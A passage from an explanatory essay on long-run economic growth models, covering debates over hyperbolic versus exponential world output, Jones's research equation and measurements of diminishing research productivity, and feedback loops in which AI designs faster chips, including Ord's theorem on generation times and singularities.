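The sum of exponentials differs from the data by 1.8% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in 2004. This comparison favors the exponentials, because they have eight adjustable numbers to the hyperbola's three. A better test is to fit the sum only to figures up to 1900. The sum then predicts that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The second version, which Hanson prefers, predicts only a 22-fold increase.

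Both of Hanson's models have also overestimated recent growth, though by less than Roodman's. When two phases are equally large, the economy grows at the average of their rates, so the second version implies growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020. The simple sum implies about 4.6%.

Hanson estimates the next growth phase by assuming that its speed-up will resemble earlier ones. In the second version, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson also adds an earlier phase, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. Speeding up industry by the same factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the economy. In the abstract of the later version, Hanson describes a doubling time "measured in days, not years". But the simple sum, which has an extra phase and smaller steps, gives anything from about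 three weeks to four years, so the forecast depends heavily on how one divides the past into phases.

The date is even less certain. If the industrial phase produced as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* (2022) objects that we can learn very little about the time between transitions from so few of them.

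Hanson's phases are also closer to a hyperbola than they look. In the second version, hunting produced about nine doublings of output before farming took over, and the growth rate then doubled about eight times. If later phases followed this pattern, each would be far shorter than the last, and infinitely many would fit into a finite time. Roodman makes this point, but Hanson considers it unreasonable to expect an endless series and asks only whether there might be one more phase.

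### Acceleration without a date, and a date without precision

The demographer Ronald Lee published a model in 1988 in which growth accelerates but never reaches a singularity. In it, a larger population speeds up technological progress and higher output per person speeds up population growth, but better technology also lowers fertility. Both growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so the solutions can be double exponentials, as in Ord's example dy/dt = y·log y. Kremer later rebuilt the model around the reinvestment of output, and this change in the form of the equations restored the singularity.

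The record is evidence against the simplest equation of Lee's kind, in which output is the only variable. Such an equation implies that the growth rate rises by an equal step with every doubling of output. Output doubled about nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820 and between six and seven times afterwards, so if the growth rate started near zero, by 1820 it would have been more than half of today's. Hanson puts the doubling time around 1750 at roughly a century, which makes growth then only about a fifth as fast as since 2000. This does not rule out Lee's own model, which has two variables and allows growth to accelerate more sharply.

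Johansen and Sornette estimated a date for the singularity, 2052 ± 10, from population, world output and stock-market indices. The data constrain this date only loosely. When they fitted a hyperbola directly, many different solutions did almost equally well, so they chose dates in advance, between 2030 and 2060, and found that all of them gave acceptable curves. With the date left free, the fits gave 2078 for population and 2067 and 2068 for two American share indices. They reached 2052 by adding waves that get shorter as the singularity approaches, which brings in more adjustable numbers. They think the change of regime signalled by the singularity may already have begun.

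### How people estimated the output of 10,000 BCE

Nobody measured output in the ancient world, so Roodman calculates the first figure, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, by multiplying four million people by $400, an estimate of what a person needs to survive for a year. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that average world income was $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. For dates in between, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. This implies that Europeans became poorer after the Black Death, although the survivors probably became richer.

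From 10,000 BCE to 1500, income per person in this series rises by about 40%, while population grows roughly a hundredfold. Early output is therefore almost proportional to the population estimates, so its acceleration does not independently confirm the acceleration in population.

Hanson, Johansen and Sornette took their output figures from the economist Brad De Long, who filled the gaps differently. De Long found that between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this relationship to the previous million years. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from the period when incomes were rising above subsistence. It also implies that income rose between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison's later estimates show it falling slightly.

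For population, Kremer, De Long and Roodman all rely on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The economic historian Timothy Guinnane describes many of the atlas's estimates as "little more than guesses" in an abstract reproduced by Altmetric. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) lists educated guesses, alongside genetics and archaeology, as one of three ways to estimate early populations. Published totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but scholars copied and adjusted one another's work, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. In one database that Roodman uses to weight the figures, the uncertainty is 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

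Errors of that size can erase the acceleration in growth before modern times. If the population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and about 420 million in 1500, average growth rose from 0.04% a year in the first period to 0.06% in the second. If the figure for the year 1 was actually 50% higher, at 255 million, average growth fell slightly between the two periods.

### One long trend or a few separate accelerations

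In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that, because of these weaknesses, the record gives almost no reason to prefer a hyperbola. He estimated the feedback exponent for population from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one data point at a time. The estimate was not reliably above zero until the series reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the plausible range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. Giving more weight to longer intervals made the estimate positive for most of the record, but mainly because of one data point, for the period when farming began.

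Including later data doesn't settle the matter. Garfinkel shows this with an invented population that does not grow before 1700 and grows by 2% a year afterwards. A regression on it gives a positive B, although the growth rate changes only once and there is no feedback. A strong fit to the full record may therefore reflect little more than the Industrial Revolution.

Garfinkel leans towards the view that the Industrial Revolution was a change of phase, in which some barrier to growth fell or a new feedback loop began. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, and organised research played almost no part in their growth. The change also began in Britain. If larger populations mainly drove progress, China would have been a likelier place, since it had some thirty times as many people and broadly similar technology.

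The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that discarding the unreliable figures for the years 1 to 1500 removes some of the support for continuous acceleration, but also some of the evidence against it. In his view, a model made of several exponentials needs more adjustable numbers than a hyperbolic one and fits the better data after 1500 badly, because the growth rate kept rising. He regards Britain's lead of a few centuries over China as the kind of random variation that a hyperbolic model with shocks allows. Garfinkel answered that a change of phase could take centuries and reach countries at different times, so the shape of the world curve during the change is weak evidence.

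Roodman replied that Garfinkel's article mostly tested whether B is 1, although any positive B gives a singularity. This matters for the regression up to 1700. Its range for B includes zero but also comes very close to Roodman's 0.55, so the early data are hardly enough to distinguish exponential growth from the disputed hyperbola. Roodman also complained that few writers on either side state how the errors in their models arise, which makes claims about the better fit hard to test. But he accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes, as his own model's failure to predict 19th-century growth suggests.

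Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That is fair for the whole period, but most of the reliable evidence comes from a single acceleration after 1700, followed by decades in which the growth rate stopped rising.

### Growth after the present phase

On Roodman's curve, slow growth since 1960 is a pause in a longer acceleration. The singularity moves further away for as long as the pause lasts, but growth should eventually start rising again. For that to happen, rising output must once again increase the supply of new ideas. If it doesn't and population levels off, Davidson expects growth to decline gradually, because ideas get harder to find and the number of researchers can't keep growing.

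If history is a sequence of exponential phases, a steady growth rate is normal and is little guide to when the next phase will begin. A new phase would start as a small sector growing much faster than the rest of the economy. Hanson suggests scientific journals as a possible precedent. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. By the time such a sector noticeably affects world output, there may be little time left before it dominates growth. In Hanson's illustration, a phase with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks raises the growth rate by only 6% of its previous value in the first noticeable year. Within six years, output has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

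Under an equation like Lee's, growth could keep accelerating without the equation having to fail by some date. If the Industrial Revolution was instead a single change of phase, there is no long trend to extend in either direction. Garfinkel notes that someone convinced that growth has jumped twice could still reasonably think another jump more likely than not. He concludes only that history gives less reason to expect an explosion in growth than the hyperbola suggests.

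## The United States economy: 150 years of steady growth

World output comes both from countries that invent new technology and from countries that catch up by adopting it. The United States has long been at or near the technological frontier, so its record shows more clearly than the world's how fast new ideas raise incomes. Income per person there has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth did not speed up even though electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time.

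Americans' income has grown by 2% a year, doubling every 35 years, so they now earn about 20 times what they did 150 years ago. If their income had instead grown hyperbolically, with the exponent of 0.55 that Roodman estimated for world output, its growth rate would have risen about fivefold over that twentyfold increase.

The steadiness is puzzling because ideas help people find more ideas. In an article quoted by Conversable Economist, Jones notes that many of the great inventions also automated parts of research, for example through better scientific instruments.

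### The equation for producing ideas

Jones's research equation, which Kremer applied to world population, also describes how ideas affect the search for further ideas:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology and L is research effort. The exponent 1−β combines two opposite effects. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools and more knowledge, but they also use up the easy discoveries. If β is below 1, the help outweighs the depletion, and each researcher adds more to technology as A rises. But the growth rate is δ·L^λ/A^β, so with a fixed number of researchers it still falls if β is anywhere above zero.

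Income per person depends on the number of machines per worker but on the total stock of ideas, because any number of people can use the same idea.

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which λ = 1 and β = 0. The growth rate is then δ·L, so a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth for ever. This requires β to be exactly zero. Suppose the number of researchers is fixed and technology initially grows at 2% a year. With β = −0.1 there is a singularity after 500 years, while with β = 0.1 the growth rate halves in 500 years and keeps falling towards zero. Romer recognised the importance of this assumption, writing that "linearity in A is what makes unbounded growth possible" (quoted in Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*).

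Romer's model also implies that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. The number of American researchers rose many times over during the 20th century while the growth rate stayed flat, and in 1995 Jones proposed a positive β to account for this. The growth rate of technology then settles at λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β. With β = 3.1, λ = 1 and research effort growing at 4% a year, technology grows at 4/3.1, or about 1.3% a year.

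The two models also predict different effects from permanently doubling research effort. In Romer's, the growth rate doubles and stays twice as high. In Jones's, with the numbers above, growth speeds up temporarily and then returns to 1.3%, leaving technology 25% higher than it would otherwise have been. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calculates that if the long-run rate is 1% and β is 3, growth that starts at 2% takes 14 years to fall halfway back, to 1.5%. With β = 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, it would take about two centuries.

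### How β was measured

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, working paper 2017, final version 2020) tests whether β is zero. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. If β were zero and λ were 1, this ratio would stay constant however many researchers there were.

They measure the growth of technology as growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after accounting for additional labour and capital. To measure research effort, they divide American spending on research and development, software, books, music and films by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

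Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3% a year. Productivity growth slowed somewhat over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. The country therefore had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

In the research equation with λ = 1, research productivity is δ/A^β, so it falls β times as fast as technology grows. It fell by about 5% a year while technology grew by about 1.5% a year. Bloom and colleagues use more exact figures to obtain β = 3.4 for the whole economy, which Jones rounds to 3. At either value, even absolute improvements in technology get harder to make as technology advances.

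### Objections to the measurements

The measure of effort could overstate the growth in research. As more people attend college, the average graduate may become less talented, in which case average earnings rise more slowly than the pay of an equally able researcher. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues add 1% a year to wage growth in their 2019 online appendix, which lowers β to 2.5. Dividing by income per person instead gives 2.6. Counting researchers directly shows about the same rise in effort as the spending figures, and including researchers in other rich countries, China and Russia does not reverse the finding.

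Researchers may also duplicate each other's work. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues repeat the calculation with λ = 0.75 and find that research productivity falls by 4.1% a year. That implies a β of about 2.7, but λ/β, the returns to research, hardly changes from its earlier value of 0.29. Long-run growth depends on this ratio, so the prediction hardly changes either.

Jones suspects that official figures miss much research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm. This would bias β upwards if the missing research grew more slowly than the measured research. But β would be zero only if true research effort had stayed roughly flat since the 1930s.

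The measure of output has drawn more criticism. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that total factor productivity is a terrible measure of innovation. It does capture things other than innovation. Jones mentions that it fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, which can't have lost ideas and probably used their workers and capital less efficiently.

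Guzey and colleagues also object to defining an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed amount, exponential growth requires more and more ideas, and research productivity could be rising. But American technology, growing at 1.5% a year, only roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so research productivity still fell by a factor of about 14 when measured by absolute gains. The percentage definition is also the right one for deciding whether growth stays exponential. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title for their paper.

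Several economists have suggested that research productivity is constant within each line of products, even though it falls in the national totals. A larger population makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each may not have grown. Bloom and colleagues tested this by looking at individual crops, diseases and firms. Research productivity for seed yields fell by about 5% a year, and it fell in more than 85% of the firms they studied. Cotton was the only exception among the crops, with a rise of 1.3% a year when they included research on crop protection. These cases make the explanation unlikely, although they can't rule out constant productivity in inventing new kinds of product.

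In the newest challenge, Fort and colleagues use patents matched to American firms from 1977 to 2021 to examine separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose. A firm that raised its research spending by 1% obtained about 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more by the 2010s. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The decline was in the part of growth that patents did not explain. One possible reason is that firms now gain less from other firms' ideas.

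If patents are a fair count of ideas, these results are hard to reconcile with a β near 3. But they don't show that β is zero, because patents per researcher would rise with any β below 1. Many ideas are also never patented. In these data too, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. Both groups find that growth has not kept pace with research, but they disagree about the cause. If regulation or market structure has been holding growth back, growth may slow less when research effort stops rising.

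### Why higher output does not speed up research

Since the demographic transition, Americans no longer have more children when they become richer, so higher output no longer adds researchers by adding people.

Richer countries can also spend more on research, but this does not restore the feedback loop. If technology doubles output per person, a fixed share of output provides twice the research budget, but wages double too, so the budget hires the same number of researchers. As long as people do the research, increasing it requires a larger workforce or a larger share of workers in research, and neither rises automatically with technology.

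The remaining feedback slows growth, because better technology makes further research harder. Suppose β is 3 and a lucky discovery raises technology by 10% overnight. Each further percentage gain becomes harder, so a growth rate of 1% drops at once to 0.75% and recovers only as research effort increases. On this account, even a great invention raises the growth rate only temporarily. Jones also suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

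### Falling population growth

If people do the research and a constant share of them work in it, research effort grows only as fast as the population. Roodman raises a difficulty for this explanation. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew fairly steadily, averaging 1.7% a year since 1820. If growth in income per person were simply proportional to population growth, it would have fallen by about three quarters.

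Part of the answer is that the United States also uses ideas from abroad. Jones notes that nobody thinks Singapore's growth depends only on the ideas of its own researchers. World population growth rose until the 1960s, even as American population growth declined. Foreign research effort has also grown, as more countries have become rich enough to contribute.

The rest of the answer is that growth had other sources, which Jones estimates for the period since about 1950.

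| Source of growth in income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of workers' talents | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and each additional year raises a worker's productivity by 5% to 7%. The share of people in work rose from about 55% to 62% as more women took jobs. The third figure, a rough estimate, reflects a decline in the discrimination that had kept many women and Black Americans out of the work they did best.

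The last two rows depend on the value Jones assumes for the returns to research, λ/β. Subtracting the other sources leaves 1 percentage point of growth from new ideas. Jones assumes returns of one third and workforce growth of 1% a year, so population growth contributes 0.33 points. For a rising research share to contribute the remaining 0.67 points, that share must grow by 2% a year. If the returns were one half, population growth and the rising research share would each contribute 0.5 points.

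Kremer's version of the equation, by contrast, gives 2% growth from a population growing at 1%. Kremer counts everyone as a potential researcher, so his version doesn't separately account for a rise in the share of people doing research. Jones's version seems closer to the record, because that share did rise.

Jones's figures show how income growth could have stayed at 2% while population growth fell, but not why the other sources of growth rose at just the pace needed to keep the total steady. Slow adjustment can't be the reason if β is near 3, because growth then moves halfway to its new long-run rate in a decade or two. Roodman thinks steady growth may be a temporary departure from acceleration, or part of a transition to slower growth.

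Growth could continue without a growing number of researchers if their skills kept rising. The economist Robert Lucas proposed a model in 1988 in which skills grow exponentially because people build on the skills they already have. Jones objects that this too works only for one exact value of an exponent. A child whose parents have twice the skills would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school, and there is essentially no evidence of that. If each generation spends the same number of years in school, education makes researchers more productive by a constant factor and adds nothing further to growth.

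### When the other sources run out

Schooling, employment and the share of workers in research can't rise forever. Americans born in the 1970s received almost 14 years of schooling, and those born later seem to have received no more. Jones's figures imply that once population growth of 1% a year is the only source of growth left, income per person would grow by about 0.3% a year in the long run. It would then take more than 200 years to double, instead of 35.

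Research effort already appears to be growing more slowly. The number of American researchers grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 and by 2.1% a year between 2003 and 2018. In the rich countries as a whole, growth fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Including China and Russia almost removes the slowdown, but some Chinese research helps China catch up rather than adding to the world's stock of ideas.

The decline could take a long time. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, think the supply of researchers could keep growing quickly for a few more decades as China, India and other developing countries train more of them. Only one or two people in a thousand worldwide work in research. If development eventually multiplied their number by three to seven, incomes would end up 44% to 91% higher. Jones estimates this could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over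 a century. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and removing the barriers they face could add as much as 0.3 points more. These gains are also temporary.

The table shows what the equation implies for technology that starts out growing at 1% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3. Jones's figures imply that research effort has grown at 3% a year in recent decades.

| Growth of research effort | Growth of technology after 100 years | Technology after 100 years (now = 1) | Eventual outcome |
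|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.0% a year | 2.72 | exponential growth at 1% |
| 1% a year | 0.44% a year | 1.83 | exponential growth at 0.33% |
| 0 | 0.25% a year | 1.59 | growth slows towards zero but never ends |
| −1% a year | 0.13% a year | 1.43 | technology never exceeds 1.59 |

The last row is a serious possibility, because women in rich countries were already having only 1.7 children on average in the late 2010s, below the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. When research effort shrinks at a rate η, the research equation gives technology a ceiling:

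A0·(1 + β·g0/(λ·η))^(1/β)

where A0 is its present level and g0 its present growth rate. Romer's model has a ceiling too, since exponential growth there needs a constant number of researchers. With the same starting growth and the same decline in research effort, technology would never exceed 2.72 times its present level. Jones calls this the "empty planet" outcome, in which living standards stagnate while the population dwindles. Fewer people need not mean less research if a larger share of them become researchers, or if machines take over the work.

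## Computer chips, and computers that design faster computers

Chip design is the most direct case of machines taking over research, because a computer that designs chips can run on the chips it designs. So far people have led the work, and progress has been exponential. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend called Moore's law.

### Steady doubling from a growing research effort

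Bloom and colleagues find that keeping up that pace of doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s.

In the research equation, chips improve at the rate δ·L^λ/A^β, where A is here the number of transistors on a chip and L is the research effort behind chips. If λ is 1, a steady growth rate requires L to grow in proportion to A^β. Between 1971 and 2014, A doubled about 21 times and L doubled a little over four times, so β is about 0.2.

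With β = 0.2, each doubling of transistor counts requires 15% more research than the one before, since 2^0.2 is about 1.15. For the American economy as a whole, where β is about 3, each doubling of technology requires eight times as much research as the one before. Chips have been unusually easy to improve, but a fixed number of researchers still couldn't have kept their growth exponential. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, each doubling would have taken 15% longer than the one before, and transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three-millionfold.

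A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* is not surprised that doubling chip density takes more researchers than it used to. By the commentator's count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since 1970, so the next doubling had to add 32 million times as much density as the first, and it took only 25 times as many researchers. On those figures, each researcher added over a million times as much density as before but a smaller percentage, which is what matters for exponential growth.

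Research effort grew by nearly 7% a year because companies and governments paid for more of it. Dividing that rate by β gives growth of about 35% a year, or a doubling every two years. Faster chips helped engineers by running better design software, but they did not automatically produce more engineers, so the main feedback loop stayed open.

A dialogue in *Sustained Strong Recursion* explains the difference with savings. Someone who buys $100 of bonds every year earns interest, but would still buy only $100 of bonds the year after a $10,000 windfall. Feedback requires the amount reinvested to rise with the amount earned. For chips, each improvement would have to increase the research effort that goes into the next one.

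### When the designers run on the chips

Suppose that computers do all the design work, and that designers running on chips twice as fast finish in half the time. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

so the speed goes to infinity after four years. Ord uses these numbers to retell a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985).

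In Solomonoff's version, artificial researchers join the human ones gradually. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1.

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c

R stands for spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the initial prices buys as much research capacity as the entire human community has. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years while c stays at 1, which was roughly the pace in 1985. Combining the two equations gives

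dc/dt = 0.087·(c² − 1) + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates and growth is hyperbolic with B = 1. Any positive amount of spending leads to a singularity. Solomonoff puts it 4.6 years away if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so cutting spending by 99% delays it by only 17 years.

Solomonoff guessed that 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year would then make R equal to 0.1 and put the singularity in about 2036. He wrote that infinities in science usually mark where equations stop being valid, so he did not take this one literally, but he did expect the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even that depended on computing continuing to get cheaper, which had so far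 required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

His second equation leaves out diminishing returns, since it has a community of fixed size doubling x every four years forever. We can correct for this with the figures from Bloom and colleagues if we take the transistor count as a measure of how much design work a chip can do. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A/A^0.2, so B is 0.8. Each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the whole series takes 4.7 years instead of 4.

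Duplicated work makes more difference. With λ = 0.5, the same historical record implies a β of 0.1, so B falls to 0.4 and the series ends after 8.3 years. The loop gain, λ/β, is 5 in both cases. Solomonoff, however, suggested in an afterthought that doubling the size of one large machine would more than double its research output, because its parts would share ideas much better than separate people do. That would make λ greater than 1.

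Forethought also starts from a value of about 5. If human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, automating only the thinking lowers the value to about 3. Better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI systems, which might double it to 6. As easy improvements run out, it falls to perhaps 4, and it may already be lower because experts think the present kind of chip is approaching fundamental limits. Forethought gives a probability of roughly 65% that improvements in chip technology alone would make AI progress accelerate, if AI did all the research and no regulation or other human constraint held it back. The adjustments are guesses, especially the doubling from 3 to 6, but even 3 is well above the threshold of 1.

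### How small the improvements can be

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, begins with a strong version, in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. One discovery might halve the computation that a task needs, and another might double the number of circuits in a given space. People who add knowledge at a steady rate then produce Moore's law. If computers also contribute, in proportion to their speed V, the solution is

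V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

with t negative and the singularity at t = 0. Long before then, this curve is almost exactly exponential. If speed at first doubles every two years, it is less than 1% above the exponential 14 years before the singularity, and 55% above it three years before. A long record of steady doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that is already closing.

Moravec considered this version too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. When he assumed that speed rises only as the square of knowledge, the singularity remained. When he assumed that speed rises in proportion to knowledge, growth was only exponential.

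The same condition applies to successive generations of chips. Suppose each generation requires the same amount of design work, and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The design times are then proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. If the first generation takes two years, infinitely many generations are finished within 3.3 years of the start. The singularity occurs even though the percentage improvement per generation shrinks towards zero, falling from 21% between the tenth and eleventh generations to 2% between the hundredth and 101st.

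If the nth generation is only n times as fast as the first, the design times are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, locates the boundary between the two cases more precisely, using equations like the y·log y example at the start. For generations of chips, a speed proportional to n·log n still grows too slowly for a singularity, while one proportional to n·(log n)² grows fast enough.

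### What happens when each cycle takes time

A chip design helps nobody until someone has made the chip, so progress comes in cycles. A continuous equation ignores this delay and assumes that the slightest improvement in a chip speeds up the design of the next one at once. Ord compares the cycles to the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are too short to hear, so a continuous equation describes the howl well enough. The steps in chip development last months or years, so they are harder to ignore.

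Let A_n be the level of technology after n cycles. Each cycle adds an amount that depends on the level already reached:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the first five cycles raise A to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after the length of one cycle, when A in the stepwise version has only doubled.

With a fixed generation time, the stepwise version never becomes infinite, whatever f is, because only finitely many cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Ord also considers a continuous equation with a delay, in which growth at each moment depends on the level of technology a fixed time earlier. This equation can also produce faster-than-exponential growth but no singularity.

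For a singularity, the cycles themselves have to shrink towards zero. Ord proves that one occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about dividing a journey into infinitely many steps.
2. The improvements add up to an infinite total.

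Both conditions are necessary, because finitely many finite improvements can't reach infinity, and neither can infinitely many improvements whose total is finite. If both hold, technology passes every finite level before the cycles' total time has passed. In the table's examples, the first cycle takes two years and A starts at 1. The second and fourth rows are Ord's examples, with the times rescaled to match.

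| Length of the nth cycle | Effect of the nth cycle on A | Total length of all cycles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 2 years | adds A² | infinite | double-exponential growth, no singularity |
| 2/n years | multiplies A by 2^A | infinite | far faster growth, no singularity |
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, … years | adds 1 | 4 years | singularity |
| 2/n^1.01 years | adds 1/n | about 201 years | singularity |
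| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, … years | adds 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 4 years | A rises from 1 to 3, no singularity |

In the second row, the first three cycles take A from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth raises it to a 620-digit number. In the fourth row, the first ten cycles together add less than 3. Yet only the fourth row has a singularity, because its cycles shrink slightly faster. The difference would be almost impossible to measure, since even the thousandth cycle is only about 7% shorter in the fourth row than in the second.

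The theorem also limits what we can learn from doubling times. A loop that doubles its input in one second and one that quadruples its input in two seconds have the same doubling time but different generation times. In the example with f(A) = A², the doubling time falls from one cycle to less than a tenth of a cycle by the fifth, although the cycles never get shorter. Shrinking doubling times are therefore evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, but a singularity also requires shrinking generation times.

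### Why chips cannot improve instantly

Solomonoff's series satisfies both of Ord's conditions, but by the twentieth doubling it leaves about two minutes to design, make and install a new chip. Faster computers directly shorten only the computing part of the cycle. The manufacturer still has to build each chip in layers, and every layer involves physical and chemical processes that take time. Engineers then have to test the finished chips for faults that the simulations missed, and if a fault is serious, the chip has to be made again. If the design needs a new manufacturing process, someone also has to build the equipment and perhaps a new plant. Forethought treats chip research as virtual work that AI could do directly, but points out that AI would need robots to take over building chip factories.

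These steps could become shorter. Better simulations could replace some tests, and better machines could manufacture chips more quickly. Ord expects such changes to shorten many feedback loops by a substantial factor, but thinks each loop will eventually reach a minimum time.

That minimum depends on what is being improved. A new design for an existing manufacturing process can go into production much sooner than a new process can. According to Ord, a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades to design. He argues that short loops can't replace the long ones, because a short loop improves only a small part of the whole system and soon stops producing gains if the other parts stay the same. By that reasoning, designers who could redesign a chip every week would still depend on slower improvements in manufacturing.

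Suppose the first doubling takes two years, of which 18 months are design and six months are manufacturing and testing. Each doubling of speed halves the design time, but manufacturing and testing still take six months. The table counts one doubling per cycle and compares this case with human designers who keep up Moore's law and with Solomonoff's series.

| Number of doublings | Human designers (years) | Designers on chips, no minimum (years) | Designers on chips, six-month minimum (years) |
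|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 20 | just under 4 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 40 | just under 4 | 13.0 |
| infinitely many | never | 4 | never |

The six-month minimum removes the singularity. By year 4, when chip speed would become infinite without the minimum, it has doubled only twice. But it still doubles ten times in eight years, compared with four times with human designers, so the chips end up about a thousand times as fast as at the start instead of 16 times.

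### The path that Ord expects

Ord thinks a feedback loop with a minimum generation time would probably go through four phases. At first, growth is exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time is close to its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, technology nears a ceiling and growth levels off, so the last two phases together form a logistic curve.

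The last column of the table shows the middle part of this path. Most of the acceleration happens in the first five doublings, and after that each doubling takes barely more than six months.

The third phase is exponential only if each cycle improves chips by a constant percentage, which Ord finds plausible but does not prove. If each cycle instead adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. While a factory spends six months making and testing one generation, ever faster designers can do more and more work on the next. If that extra work makes each percentage improvement larger than the last, growth stays faster than exponential even though the cycles have stopped shrinking. The extra work helps much less if designers mostly need the results of physical tests.

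Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits on computing, which would lower the ceiling. If silicon can improve only another thousandfold, the chips in the example reach the ceiling after ten doublings, in year 8, and the fast exponential phase lasts about two and a half years. A different technology could raise the ceiling, but developing it might make the generation time much longer again. Forethought expects the loop gain to fall below 1 as the system approaches physical limits, so progress would slow before stopping.

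### How much the missing singularity matters

Ord's theorem is more useful for working out when a continuous equation will fail than for ruling out an infinity that, Ord says, hardly anyone expected. The equation is a good approximation only while the loop can keep getting shorter as fast as the equation requires.

For chips with B = 0.8, the generation time has to fall by 43% with every doubling in speed. If it can fall from two years to one week, the equation can hold for about eight doublings, or a 330-fold improvement. If it can fall only to six months, the equation fails after two or three doublings, before chips are six times as fast. Weaker feedback delays the failure. With B = 0.1, the generation time shrinks by only 7% per doubling and would take 67 doublings to fall from two years to one week, so chips would probably reach a technological ceiling first.

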